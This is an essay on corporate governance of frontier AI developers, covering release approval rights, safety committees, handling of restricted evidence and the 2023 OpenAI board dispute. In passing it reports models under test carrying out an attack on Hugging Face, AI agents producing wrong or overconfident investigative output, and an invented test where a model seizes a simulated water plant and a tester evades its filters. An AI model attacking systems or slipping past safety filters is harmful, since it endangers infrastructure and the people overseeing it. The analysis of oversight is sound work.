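A body with the right to be told learns about a decision, often after someone else has made it. A body with the right to be consulted gives its opinion before the decision, but the decision-maker can ignore that opinion. If a body must approve a decision, the plan cannot go ahead until it agrees, whereas a plan that the body can block goes ahead unless it objects.

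The power to approve a release differs most from the power to block one when the directors do nothing. Suppose management sends a committee a long test report on Friday for a launch on Monday, and half the members are travelling. Management has to wait if the launch needs the committee's approval, but if the committee can only block it, the model comes out on Monday. Requiring approval also means management has to persuade the committee, rather than the committee having to find a problem itself before the launch.

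The table places some real arrangements on this scale. It includes Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by the listed company Alphabet.

| Developer | Decision | Who makes or proposes it | Who else has a right |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Releasing a model | Management | The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can block |
| OpenAI | Adopting the safety framework for launches | Management | The SSC approves |
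| Anthropic | Going ahead after an ordinary risk report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) are told |
| Anthropic | Going ahead when the case rests heavily on competitors' risks | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the LTBT must both approve |
| Anthropic | Changing the safety framework | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board approves after consulting the LTBT |
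| Google DeepMind | Releasing a model with a critical capability | Management | Internal councils approve |

### How OpenAI's safety committee gained its power

When OpenAI (2024) announced the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safeguards. Four directors led the committee, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. The other five members were senior technical employees, so six of the first nine members worked for the company they were reviewing.

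That September, after the review, the board made the committee an independent oversight committee of four outside directors, chaired by Zico Kolter, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Altman and the employees left the committee. Company leaders would brief it on the safety tests for major releases, and it gained authority to delay a release "along with the full board". That wording left it unclear whose decision would stand if the committee wanted a delay and the full board, where Altman still had a seat, did not.

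The October 2025 settlement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware was clearer. It made the SSC a committee of the nonprofit and let it require safeguards, up to halting a release. Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. They did make those powers somewhat more secure, because OpenAI's board had created them and could have withdrawn them, but doing so now would break a promise to the two attorneys general.

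Kolter wouldn't tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings were confidential. He answered the question in court in May 2026, when he disclosed the two formal requests for delay. He also testified that the committee had met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

This is good evidence that management takes the committee seriously, but it doesn't show how much the committee can make management give up. Kolter did not name the models or say how long the delays lasted. Management has little reason to resist a three-day delay but might resist a three-month one. The public also doesn't know what the committee feared in each case, or whether the extra time led to a better safeguard.

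The testimony also came before the Hugging Face attack in July. OpenAI later paused some training and testing as its Astra model approached a critical level of hacking ability, then restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The SSC's role in either decision is unknown.

### The mission-only rule

Because of the rule that keeps stockholders' finances out of OpenAI Group's safety and security decisions, its directors can consider only the company's mission when making them. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's directors must balance a similar public benefit against other interests. Anthropic defines it in its prospectus as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

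OpenAI has not explained publicly what it counts as a safety and security matter. Some decisions clearly qualify, such as whether a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons are good enough. Others are both commercial and safety decisions. A launch date affects revenue and determines how long testers have to examine the model. Not For Private Gain, for example, asks whether the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

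Kolter told O'Brien that his committee's subject covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including chatbots' effects on people's mental health. But the mission-only rule binds the company's directors, who may interpret it more narrowly, and Kolter has no vote on their board.

*Not For Private Gain* argues that the rule was meant for the kinds of decisions that preceded the Hugging Face attack, such as how to test an unreleased model and how soon to resume after a problem. But employees made many of those decisions, and the rule binds directors. An engineer on call has no duty under the company's charter to ignore stockholders' interests. The rule would apply to that engineer only if the directors wrote it into staff instructions.

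Not For Private Gain also lists OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule because of the incident. The concern is fair, but an accident cannot show what anyone considered beforehand. Directors who thought only about the mission could still have misjudged the danger. Minutes or messages showing that someone cited revenue as a reason to continue would be much stronger evidence.

The scope of the SSC's power is also uncertain. The settlement gives it a contractual right to approve company actions relating to safety and security, which would be stronger than a power to halt releases. OpenAI has not published the contract, whose wording would settle most of the uncertainty. If the right covers testing and internal use, the committee could have required its approval before the July tests resumed. If it covers only releases, the committee had no formal say over a model that nobody outside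 the company could use yet.

The directors could also presume that any decision within OpenAI's safety framework is a safety and security matter. Management would need the agreement of the chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) for any exception. Without this presumption, the people who want to launch a model can choose which test applies to them.

### A risk report at Anthropic

Anthropic gives its board and trust less say over individual decisions. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires a risk report every three to six months. The report covers all publicly available models and some that only staff use. It describes the dangers, the test results and the safeguards, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

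Anthropic's own specialists draft the report. Colleagues look for gaps and weak methods, and outside experts usually comment too. The report and the comments then go to chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They have to send the board and the trust their decision, the report and the internal comments, but only afterwards.

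The board and the trust normally have only this right to be told, but both must explicitly approve the report when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. In such an analysis, Anthropic argues that its models add relatively little danger because other developers' models already pose similar risks.

The exception covers the right kind of case, because every developer can point to a more reckless competitor and could use an argument from marginal risk to excuse almost anything. But the policy does not define a "major role", and it leaves judgement calls about interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer is one of the two executives whose decision might need approval, and can therefore decide that it doesn't. The trust could fix this by taking the right to decide when the exception applies, since it already receives the reports.

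Anthropic does not publish a risk report with every release. When it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. Its policy doesn't require anyone to send that analysis to the board or the trust before the launch, although Anthropic does promise the trust regular briefings. A release needs the approval of the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is an employee.

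Anthropic's directors still have their ordinary legal powers. They could instruct Amodei to delay a model, or replace him. But a board that learns of a decision afterwards can only reverse it, which is harder than refusing permission, especially if customers already use the model.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund criticised the February 2026 rewrite of the policy, on which the current version is based. The earlier policy had implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, and the rewrite removed that language. Anthropic argued that a developer that paused alone might let less careful competitors take the lead. Williams and Freund largely accept this, noting that the old promise already had an escape clause. They suggest that Anthropic could restore some of the lost accountability with little effort by requiring the board to approve the deployment of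 any model above a certain capability level.

Anthropic promises to delay in a few situations. If it has or will soon have a model that can automate most AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. It can also pause whenever it chooses, as Anthropic (2026) clarified in April.

### The November 2026 training delay

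Anthropic used that freedom in the autumn. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Anthropic delayed it mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it pursues the aims its developers intend). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the main passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

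Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October mentioned a training delay of more than a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. Investors could therefore already have read about the delay when Lotz (2026) presented it as new information in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

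Amodei says "we" made the decision, without identifying who that was. No evidence has emerged that the board or the trust proposed the delay, approved it or gave an opinion on it. A decision by executives alone would fit the safety policy, which lets them choose to be more cautious without asking anyone. The board and the trust probably knew about the delay, though. American securities law requires a majority of a company's directors to sign a prospectus of this kind, so most of Anthropic's board should have been aware of the delay by 26 October.

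Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider saw Anthropic's original schedule or can check when training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to end the delay. The post still argues that Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The criticism about ending the delay is more important. Anthropic could have given a trust whose members own no shares the right to approve the restart, which would have provided an independent check without publishing any security details.

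### A developer inside a listed company

Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, is a listed company with no trust or nonprofit above it. The February 2025 version of DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks. When a model reached one, a governance body had to find the safety case adequate before general release. The framework named internal bodies, such as the AGI Safety Council led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and gave Alphabet's board no specific role.

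An internal council can be an effective check because its members understand the tests and can meet the same day, but they work for the company that wants to release the model. Alphabet's directors could still intervene through its chief executive, as any board can. The directors would first need to hear about the problem, and would then judge any delay by what was best for Alphabet and its stockholders.

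### What a delay is worth

Whether a delay is worthwhile can depend on whose losses the directors may count. Suppose a developer could delay a model to run one more test, at a cost of $40 million. Staff estimate a 2% chance that the model has a fault that would cause $5 billion of harm. The test would catch 70% of such faults, and staff would repair any it caught.

The expected saving is 2% × 70% × $5 billion, or $70 million. The delay costs $40 million, so its net benefit is $30 million. The saving equals the cost when the chance of a fault is $40 million ÷ (70% × $5 billion), or about 1.1%. If the chance is lower than that, the developer should release the model without the test.

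If the entire $40 million is lost profit, the directors may not count it under OpenAI's rule, so the break-even point falls to zero. Any chance of a fault would then justify this delay and the next one. Never releasing a model would be a poor way to benefit humanity, so the directors also have to count what outsiders lose from a delay.

Suppose instead that $30 million of the cost is lost profit and $10 million is value lost to users. Of the $5 billion of harm, the company's stockholders bear $1 billion and everyone else bears $4 billion.

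| Whose losses count | Cost of the delay | Expected harm avoided at 2% | Break-even chance of a fault | Decision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, equally | $40 million | $70 million | 1.1% | Delay |
| Stockholders' only | $30 million | $14 million | 4.3% | Release |
| Outsiders' only, as under the mission-only rule | $10 million | $56 million | 0.4% | Delay |

The same model and the same test lead to different decisions, depending on whose interests directors count. Directors who considered only stockholders' money would release a model that they ought to hold back based on the figures for everyone. Courts would allow an ordinary company's directors to consider more than stockholders' money, since a disaster could also ruin the company's reputation, but would not require them to. For Anthropic's directors, the decision would depend on how they weighed the three interests they must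 balance.

The calculation can also show when to stop delaying. Of 1,000 models like this one, 20 would have the fault and the test would catch 14. Six of the 986 models that pass would still be faulty, so a clean result lowers the chance of a fault to about 0.6%. Directors who count everyone's losses would then release the model. Under the mission-only rule, they would run a second test of the same quality, because 0.6% is still above that rule's 0.4% threshold. A second clean result would lower the chance to about 0.2%, and they would release the model. This assumes that the second test could catch what the first one missed, which is unlikely if both tests miss the same kinds of fault.

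Nobody knows these inputs precisely. If the test caught only 35% of faults, the break-even point in the first version would double to 2.3%, and the developer should skip the test. The directors should therefore spend more time on how good the test is than on the arithmetic. They should also ask for the range of the experts' estimates of the chance of a fault. If those run from 0.5% to 5%, the board needs to know that the experts disagree, which the average would not show.

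The harm a delay does to a developer is also uncertain. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning its training delay made headlines, according to Tech Trenches. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay, but nor does it suggest they expected a large loss. A longer delay can do more harm. Tech Trenches also reports Amodei saying that holding back the Mythos model from February to June probably lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead.

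The mission-only rule leaves a large gap, because an executive could argue that the lost $30 million would have paid for safety research and so belongs in the calculation. The OpenAI Foundation could make a similar argument about its own shares, which Not For Private Gain values at nearly $200 billion and which fund its charitable work. The argument is partly right, since a bankrupt developer can't do safety research. But if directors accept it routinely, they will in effect be weighing stockholders' interests, which the rule excludes. Directors could limit its use by requiring management to identify the particular safety project that the delay would cancel.

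### Approving each release or only the rules

A board can approve every release, or it can approve the rules and leave release decisions to management. Approving the rules suits part-time directors better because they can spend several weeks on a safety framework and consult experts without delaying a launch. Management can then update a product without arranging a board meeting, and everyone knows the standard in advance.

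However, rules can fall behind the models. Not For Private Gain noted that by September 2026 OpenAI had not updated its main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, since April 2025. The company had planned to add safeguards for models with critical capabilities before any model reached that level, but it worked them out only after designating Astra as critical for hacking. OpenAI had recognised the problem in August and promised an update. A board that only approved rules would have had none to apply to the most dangerous model the company had built.

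Rules can change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Most of the changes were small, but the first removed the implied promise to pause. Under the policy, the board approves changes, so its control depends on its willingness to refuse them. Rules can also be too detailed. In 2024 Anthropic dropped a plan for the board to approve its safety tests in advance, because the best tests changed too often.

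Having the board approve every release would solve the problem of outdated rules but take up much of directors' time. Suppose a developer releases 12 models a year and each takes a director ten hours to review. The reviews would take 120 hours, half the total time of a director who works 30 eight-hour days a year. Directors would start to approve minor updates without reading the reports, and might do the same with a major release. Executives could also use the board's approval as a defence if something went wrong.

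The better design for a frontier developer combines the two. The board approves the framework and any change that weakens it. Its safety committee can block any release, and management must send it a short summary at least five working days before each one. The committee must give its approval if:

- the model reaches a new danger threshold
- the framework has no safeguards for what the model can do
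- management wants an exception to the framework
- the case for release relies on competitors' risks
- the head of safety or an outside assessor objects.

If three of the 12 releases met one of these conditions, and the other nine took an hour each, a director would need 39 hours a year for all 12. A national institute that publishes a weather model could rely on approved rules alone if its staff know when to ask for an exception.

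These rights should begin before release. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, and someone could steal a model's weights as soon as training produces them. So the committee should also approve the start of the largest training runs and the first wide use of a new model by staff. Anthropic has taken a small step in this direction with an experimental rule to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable. The rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research, but it could give that decision to the trust.

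For each decision, the minutes should record the estimates the committee relied on, including the chance of a fault, the share of faults the tests would catch and the cost of waiting. Management could otherwise easily remember every delay as a waste of money, because a fault that testers catch in time never hurts anyone.

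## Handling evidence that cannot be widely shared

If minutes explain why a committee delayed a model, a thief or terrorist who reads them may learn what the model can do and which safeguard failed. An organisation has good reason to keep such details from most people, but its directors still have to make the decision, and they need to see the evidence to judge it.

### Five kinds of sensitive evidence

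The board can decide in advance who may read each kind of evidence and for how long, since marking a paper "confidential" doesn't settle either question.

| Kind of evidence | Who on the board sees it | Form | Minutes | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability results | The safety committee sees everything; every director sees the result, its uncertainty and any disagreement | Full paper in a reading room, shorter paper for the rest | Decision, reasons and estimates in the main minutes; methods in a sealed annex | The committee decides every six months; a method that would help build a weapon may stay secret for good |
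| Unpatched security flaws | The committee chair and one technical director see the details; every director learns the severity and the repair date | Spoken briefing or one numbered copy | Reference number, owner and deadline | When a fix is out and users have had time to install it |
| Classified material | Directors with a security clearance and a need to know | Government-approved rooms and computers only | Classified record kept there; the main minutes mention the briefing if the rules allow | When the government declassifies it |
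| Legally privileged advice | Every director except one whose interests in the matter oppose the organisation's | Separate document, apart from business papers | Topic and the fact that a lawyer advised; the advice goes in an annex | When the organisation waives privilege or a court overrides it |
| Allegations about named people | Two or three directors with no ties to those involved; the whole board if it must decide the outcome | Investigator's report, without witnesses' names where possible | Case number and decision | The directors concerned learn the outcome when the case closes; witnesses' names stay protected |

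Some papers contain more than one kind of sensitive evidence. For example, a paper reporting that a model found an unpatched flaw in widely used software describes both a dangerous capability and the flaw itself. The board should apply the relevant rule to each part, because applying the strictest rule to the whole paper would hide the test result along with the flaw.

Legal privilege is the easiest restriction to abuse. It protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, but not the underlying facts, as the US Supreme Court confirmed in *Upjohn v. United States* in 1981. Copying a lawyer into an email about a failed safety test doesn't make the failure privileged. The board's secretary should put the facts and the business reasons in the main minutes, since stockholders who sue may obtain them and a court will want to see that the directors took care.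 The lawyer's advice should go in a removable annex.

The chief executive's staff often prepare and send board papers, so someone else has to keep the evidence when allegations are about the chief executive. The evidence OpenAI's directors gathered in 2023, for example, concerned its chief executive, Sam Altman.

### How secrecy gives management control

Restricting evidence makes a leak less likely, but it also lets management choose what the board knows. The person who decides that a paragraph is too sensitive to share usually works for the chief executive, and a director who sees only the redacted version can't tell whether the paragraph gave instructions for a cyberattack or described an embarrassing mistake.

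Fear of leaks is a weak reason to withhold a result from directors when many employees have already read it. Anthropic gives its full risk reports to at least 200 staff, so adding its seven directors and three trustees would increase the number of readers by at most 5%. Outside directors do bring some extra risk, because they have other employers and may read papers on poorly protected devices. But that risk seldom justifies more than controlling how they read the evidence.

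### What directors have a legal right to see

A director of a Delaware company can examine its books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. If the company refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, where the company has to prove that the purpose is improper. The court can attach conditions, such as a ban on copying.

A director's right to information usually extends to legal advice. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the court held that a company generally cannot use privilege to keep a director from seeing advice its lawyers gave during that director's term. It recognised exceptions where the directors had agreed to a restriction beforehand, the board had openly formed a special committee with its own lawyers, or the director and the company had clearly become opponents.

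Directors of British companies can inspect their company's accounting records under the Companies Act 2006 and its other books under older case law. A court may refuse to help a director who wants the information for an improper purpose. The trustees of a charitable company, such as the Alan Turing Institute, are also its directors, so they have these rights.

A director's legal right to the company's records has large gaps in practice. A director has to know that a document exists before demanding it, and a lawsuit to enforce the right takes far longer than a launch. National security law overrides the right for classified material. The right also belongs only to directors, so Anthropic's trustees depend on their contractual right to request information, which has its own exceptions. At OpenAI Group, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano lack the legal right because they are observers. Kolter's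 right under the settlement covers what the directors regularly receive, and management could argue that this excludes a one-off paper on a security flaw. The OpenAI Foundation could close that gap by asking for a written promise that its observers will see every paper on safety or security.

### Four ways to check what management withholds

A small subcommittee can read all the restricted evidence on the full board's behalf. It should have at least three members. Most should be independent of management, and at least two should be able to judge the technical evidence. For classified work, the members also need security clearances. They should tell the other directors what decision the evidence supports, how confident they are and whether any of them disagreed. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on a board committee's report, so the others can vote without seeing the restricted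 evidence. They lose that protection if they know the committee hasn't read it.

A reading room makes it easy to check whether subcommittee members have read restricted papers. Members read numbered copies there, without phones, and leave their notes behind. The board's secretary runs the room and records who read each paper and for how long. If only one of three members has opened a paper before the meeting, the chair should postpone the vote. Members who live far away could use a locked-down laptop for most papers, but not for classified ones.

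The secretary should keep a log of everything management has withheld from the full board. Each entry gives the kind of evidence, who withheld it and why, which directors have seen it, and when the committee will reconsider the decision. Any director can ask the committee chair to release an item, and the committee's own lawyer can advise if management objects. Internal audit could compare the stated reasons in ten entries each quarter with the original papers.

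Direct access to the staff who ran a test is the most valuable of these remedies, because a log covers only what management admits to removing. A tester can tell the committee about an experiment that never reached a draft. Committee members should be able to call any tester without going through a manager, and staff need to know that such calls are safe. After OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their former colleagues no longer knew where the line was. A board can remove such doubt by ruling that staff never breach confidentiality by telling a safety committee member something, except where the law on classified material forbids it.

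### Cleared directors at foreign-owned defence contractors

American defence contractors with foreign owners have long had boards on which some directors are not allowed to see everything. The US government lets such a company do classified work only if the owner gives up some control. Under a common arrangement, the special security agreement, inside directors represent the foreign parent. Outside directors are US citizens with security clearances and no earlier ties to the company or its parent, and the government must approve them. Some of the company's own cleared executives also serve on the board.

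The outside directors must outnumber the inside directors. The outside directors and the cleared executives form a Government Security Committee, which oversees the protection of classified and export-controlled material. The parent's representatives do not sit on it. The committee reports every year to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which also inspects the company. BAE Systems, Inc., the American arm of the British defence group, works this way.

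An AI developer could copy the defence contractor's standing committee, its outside members and the yearly report to somebody who can check it. The rest of the model fits less well. The government decides what is secret at a defence contractor and whom to trust with it, whereas an AI developer's management makes most of those decisions itself. The model is also meant to keep information from the company's owner. OpenAI's controlling owner is the nonprofit that has to protect the mission, so copying the model exactly there would hide the evidence from the people who most need it.

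For classified work, a developer or national institute has little choice but to use directors with security clearances. Clearances can take months, so the board should apply for at least two before the first secret briefing. If only one director has a clearance, nobody else on the board can challenge that person's account.

### Anthropic's rules on redaction

Anthropic's safety policy allows it to redact a risk report to comply with the law or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, among other reasons. Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction in the public version and aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees get the full report, and all staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. The policy gives no grounds for redacting the copy that goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

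Circulating the full report widely inside Anthropic makes a misleading redaction risky, because any of the 200 readers can compare it with the redacted version and object. But those readers all work for Anthropic, and they may not notice if the full report omits a test.

As a second check, Anthropic must commission an outside review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that an outsider could not meaningfully judge the company's conclusions. A highly capable model is broadly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that has helped to double the pace of AI progress. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each decide that the redactions are that extensive.

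The first condition depends on Anthropic's own conclusion about its model. Since April 2026, when Anthropic published version 3.2 of the policy, the trust has been able to ask for a review of any risk report, even when that condition isn't met. The trust also has to approve the reviewers, although Anthropic chooses the candidates. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company.

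Reviewers see nearly all of the report, because Anthropic may redact their copy only to obey the law or preserve its legal rights. They must keep confidential details secret but are otherwise free to criticise Anthropic. They publish their opinion on whether the public redactions are reasonable and whether any hidden material matters to their disagreements with the report. This published opinion is the best feature of the policy, because readers can learn from it whether the material they can't see is important.

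The timing of the reviews is weaker, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already made their decision by the time reviewers comment. Reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within another 30 days. Anthropic hopes to complete reviews before the board and the trust receive the report, and may later require this. The trust could insist that the review come first for any report on a highly capable model.

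### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's protocols, published on 16 November 2026, govern outside assessors who work on its premises. They cover the scope of each assessment, security, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. The four organisations have different terms, and two have described theirs in some detail.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's tests of model alignment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI approves the team and decides on any request for more access. OpenAI provides computing and equipment but pays no fee. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. Transluce will publish what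 it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce goes first to its contact at OpenAI. It can then take the dispute to executives and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and if that doesn't settle it, Transluce can approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings. These rights give the SSC evidence that management hasn't edited. The published terms don't say whether the committee can order management to grant access, so the committee should settle that before the first dispute.

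Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, works under terms that restrict what it can publish from conversations. If an engineer tells Apollo that nobody was watching a particular test, for example, Apollo can publish that only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, according to the terms as quoted by thezvi. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the right to explain such limits in public as an essential part of the agreement.

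Boise State Public Radio reported that Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on a pre-approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others. An employee with something awkward to report may still keep quiet if the company has to hear about the conversation first.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of it. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the criticism is reasonable, especially from the standpoint of the public, who will see only the redacted findings. The SSC is better placed because it gets Transluce's full findings. Restrictions on access matter more to the committee than redaction does, because Transluce can't report on documents it hasn't seen.

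Investigators can miss as much evidence through lack of time as through redactions. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on OpenAI's premises, Mother Jones reported, and so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. A committee that commissions such an investigation should ask how much of the evidence the investigators read themselves.

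As thezvi points out, none of the four November assessments is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The SSC could commission that review itself. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September give the company time to fix problems before assessors publish. That delay is sensible for an unpatched flaw, but the SSC should still receive urgent findings at once.

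### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist attack by quantum computers, and the companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

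Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them gave criminals little to exploit.

There is no public record of either company's board having a role in handling the December findings. The joint statement doesn't mention the directors, the SSC or Anthropic's trust. They may have known everything, since a short public statement would not normally describe board meetings. But outsiders can't tell whether a board approved the secrecy, heard about it afterwards or wasn't told.

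The usual rule for ending a restriction also works badly here because the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. There is no patch to wait for, so users have to move to different cryptography. Both companies had planned to move in several years' time but now aim for the first half of 2027. The US National Security Agency has urged organisations that own, run or supply national security systems to speed up too, according to ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*. Other organisations may take much longer, and a restriction with no end date can easily become permanent.

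Directors don't need the mathematics to oversee this. They could ask management:

- Which of our systems depend on the weakened cryptography, and when will each one move?
- How many people can read the findings, and who approved them?
- Which of our models could find the weaknesses again, and who can use those models?
- Does a law prevent us from telling the whole board more, or has an official only asked us not to?
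- On what date will we reconsider the restriction?

The fourth question matters because management could end the discussion by mentioning the government. A classification order binds the company, but the directors can decide how to respond to a request from an official, which may deserve respect. They should ask to see the request in writing.

### One result in two versions

The paper below concerns an invented developer, model and product. The release needs the safety committee's approval because the model has crossed a danger threshold. Committee members read the full version of the paper in the reading room, and all other directors receive the restricted version.

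| Part of the paper | Full version | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Release Model K on 14 March with filters on, or delay ten days for more tests | The same |
| Result without filters | Model K took control of a simulated water plant in 11 of 50 attempts, or 22% (95% range: 13% to 35%). The previous model succeeded once in 50. Our threshold is 10% | The same, except that "industrial plant" replaces "water plant" |
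| How it succeeded | It used an unknown flaw in the login system of the Valvex 4 controller. Annex A gives the steps | It used an unknown flaw in a commercial product. See withheld item 1 |
| Result with filters | 2 of 50 attempts, or 4% (95% range: 1% to 13%). A skilled tester got past the filters in six hours; Annex B explains how | The same figures and time. See withheld item 2 |
| Limits of the tests | Staff stopped each attempt after two hours. With eight hours and no filters, the model succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts | The same |
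| Disagreement | The head of product supports release. The head of testing wants 100 eight-hour attempts with filters on first | The same |
| Who else knows | 14 staff, and the maker of the Valvex 4 since 2 March | 14 staff, and the product's maker since 2 March |
| Withheld from this version | Nothing | Item 1: product and flaw. The chief information security officer removed these because no patch exists. Review when the maker issues one, or on 31 May if earlier. Item 2: method of passing the filters. The head of safety removed this to prevent misuse. Review after repair, or on 31 May if earlier |
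| Independent check | The committee's outside reviewer has read this version | The reviewer confirms that nothing removed would change the choice between release and delay |

A manager who wanted to launch could have reported, accurately but misleadingly, that the success rate with filters on was 4%, well below the 10% threshold. The range reaches 13%, so 50 attempts are too few to show that the filters keep the model below the threshold, and the short time limit probably made the rate lower than a patient attacker would achieve. Directors can see both problems in the restricted version without knowing which product has the flaw.

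They can also see what they would learn from the delay. If the success rate stayed at 4% in 100 longer attempts, the range would narrow to about 2% to 10%, with its upper end only just below the threshold. If the rate rose, the committee would have a strong reason to hold the model back.

The main minutes would record the decision, the vote, these figures, the two withheld items and how long each committee member spent with the full paper. Once the maker has issued a patch and its customers have had time to install it, the secretary would send item 1 to the other directors, who could then check whether the restriction had been justified.

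## Dismissing a chief executive

A board can secretly collect evidence about its chief executive and still lose the dispute that follows. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 and the following Tuesday agreed to take him back. Much of what the public knows about those five days comes from sworn testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission.

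### Four votes out of six

OpenAI's nonprofit board then had six members. Three worked for the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. OpenAI (2023) described these three as independent and noted that they held no shares in the company.

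Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* of his October 2025 testimony, he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left in quick succession, which gave him a possible majority of four votes out of six. A single change of mind would have kept Altman in his job. Sutskever had also supported removing Toner at one point, after she published an article in October 2023 that criticised OpenAI.

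The independent directors also had complaints. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026) reported Toner's testimony that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" and said directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them, according to Local News Matters. Toner said there was no single cause and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

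### A memo with one main source

When the independent directors asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots, he wrote them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, with whom he had long discussed removing Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to end the discussions.

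OpenAI's lawyer later asked Sutskever how he had checked the memo. He replied that he had fully believed Murati and had not thought to speak to the other people named in it.

| Claim in the memo | How Sutskever knew | Who else could have confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Why Altman had left an earlier job | Murati told him what a colleague, Brad Lightcap, had told her | Lightcap and the former employer |
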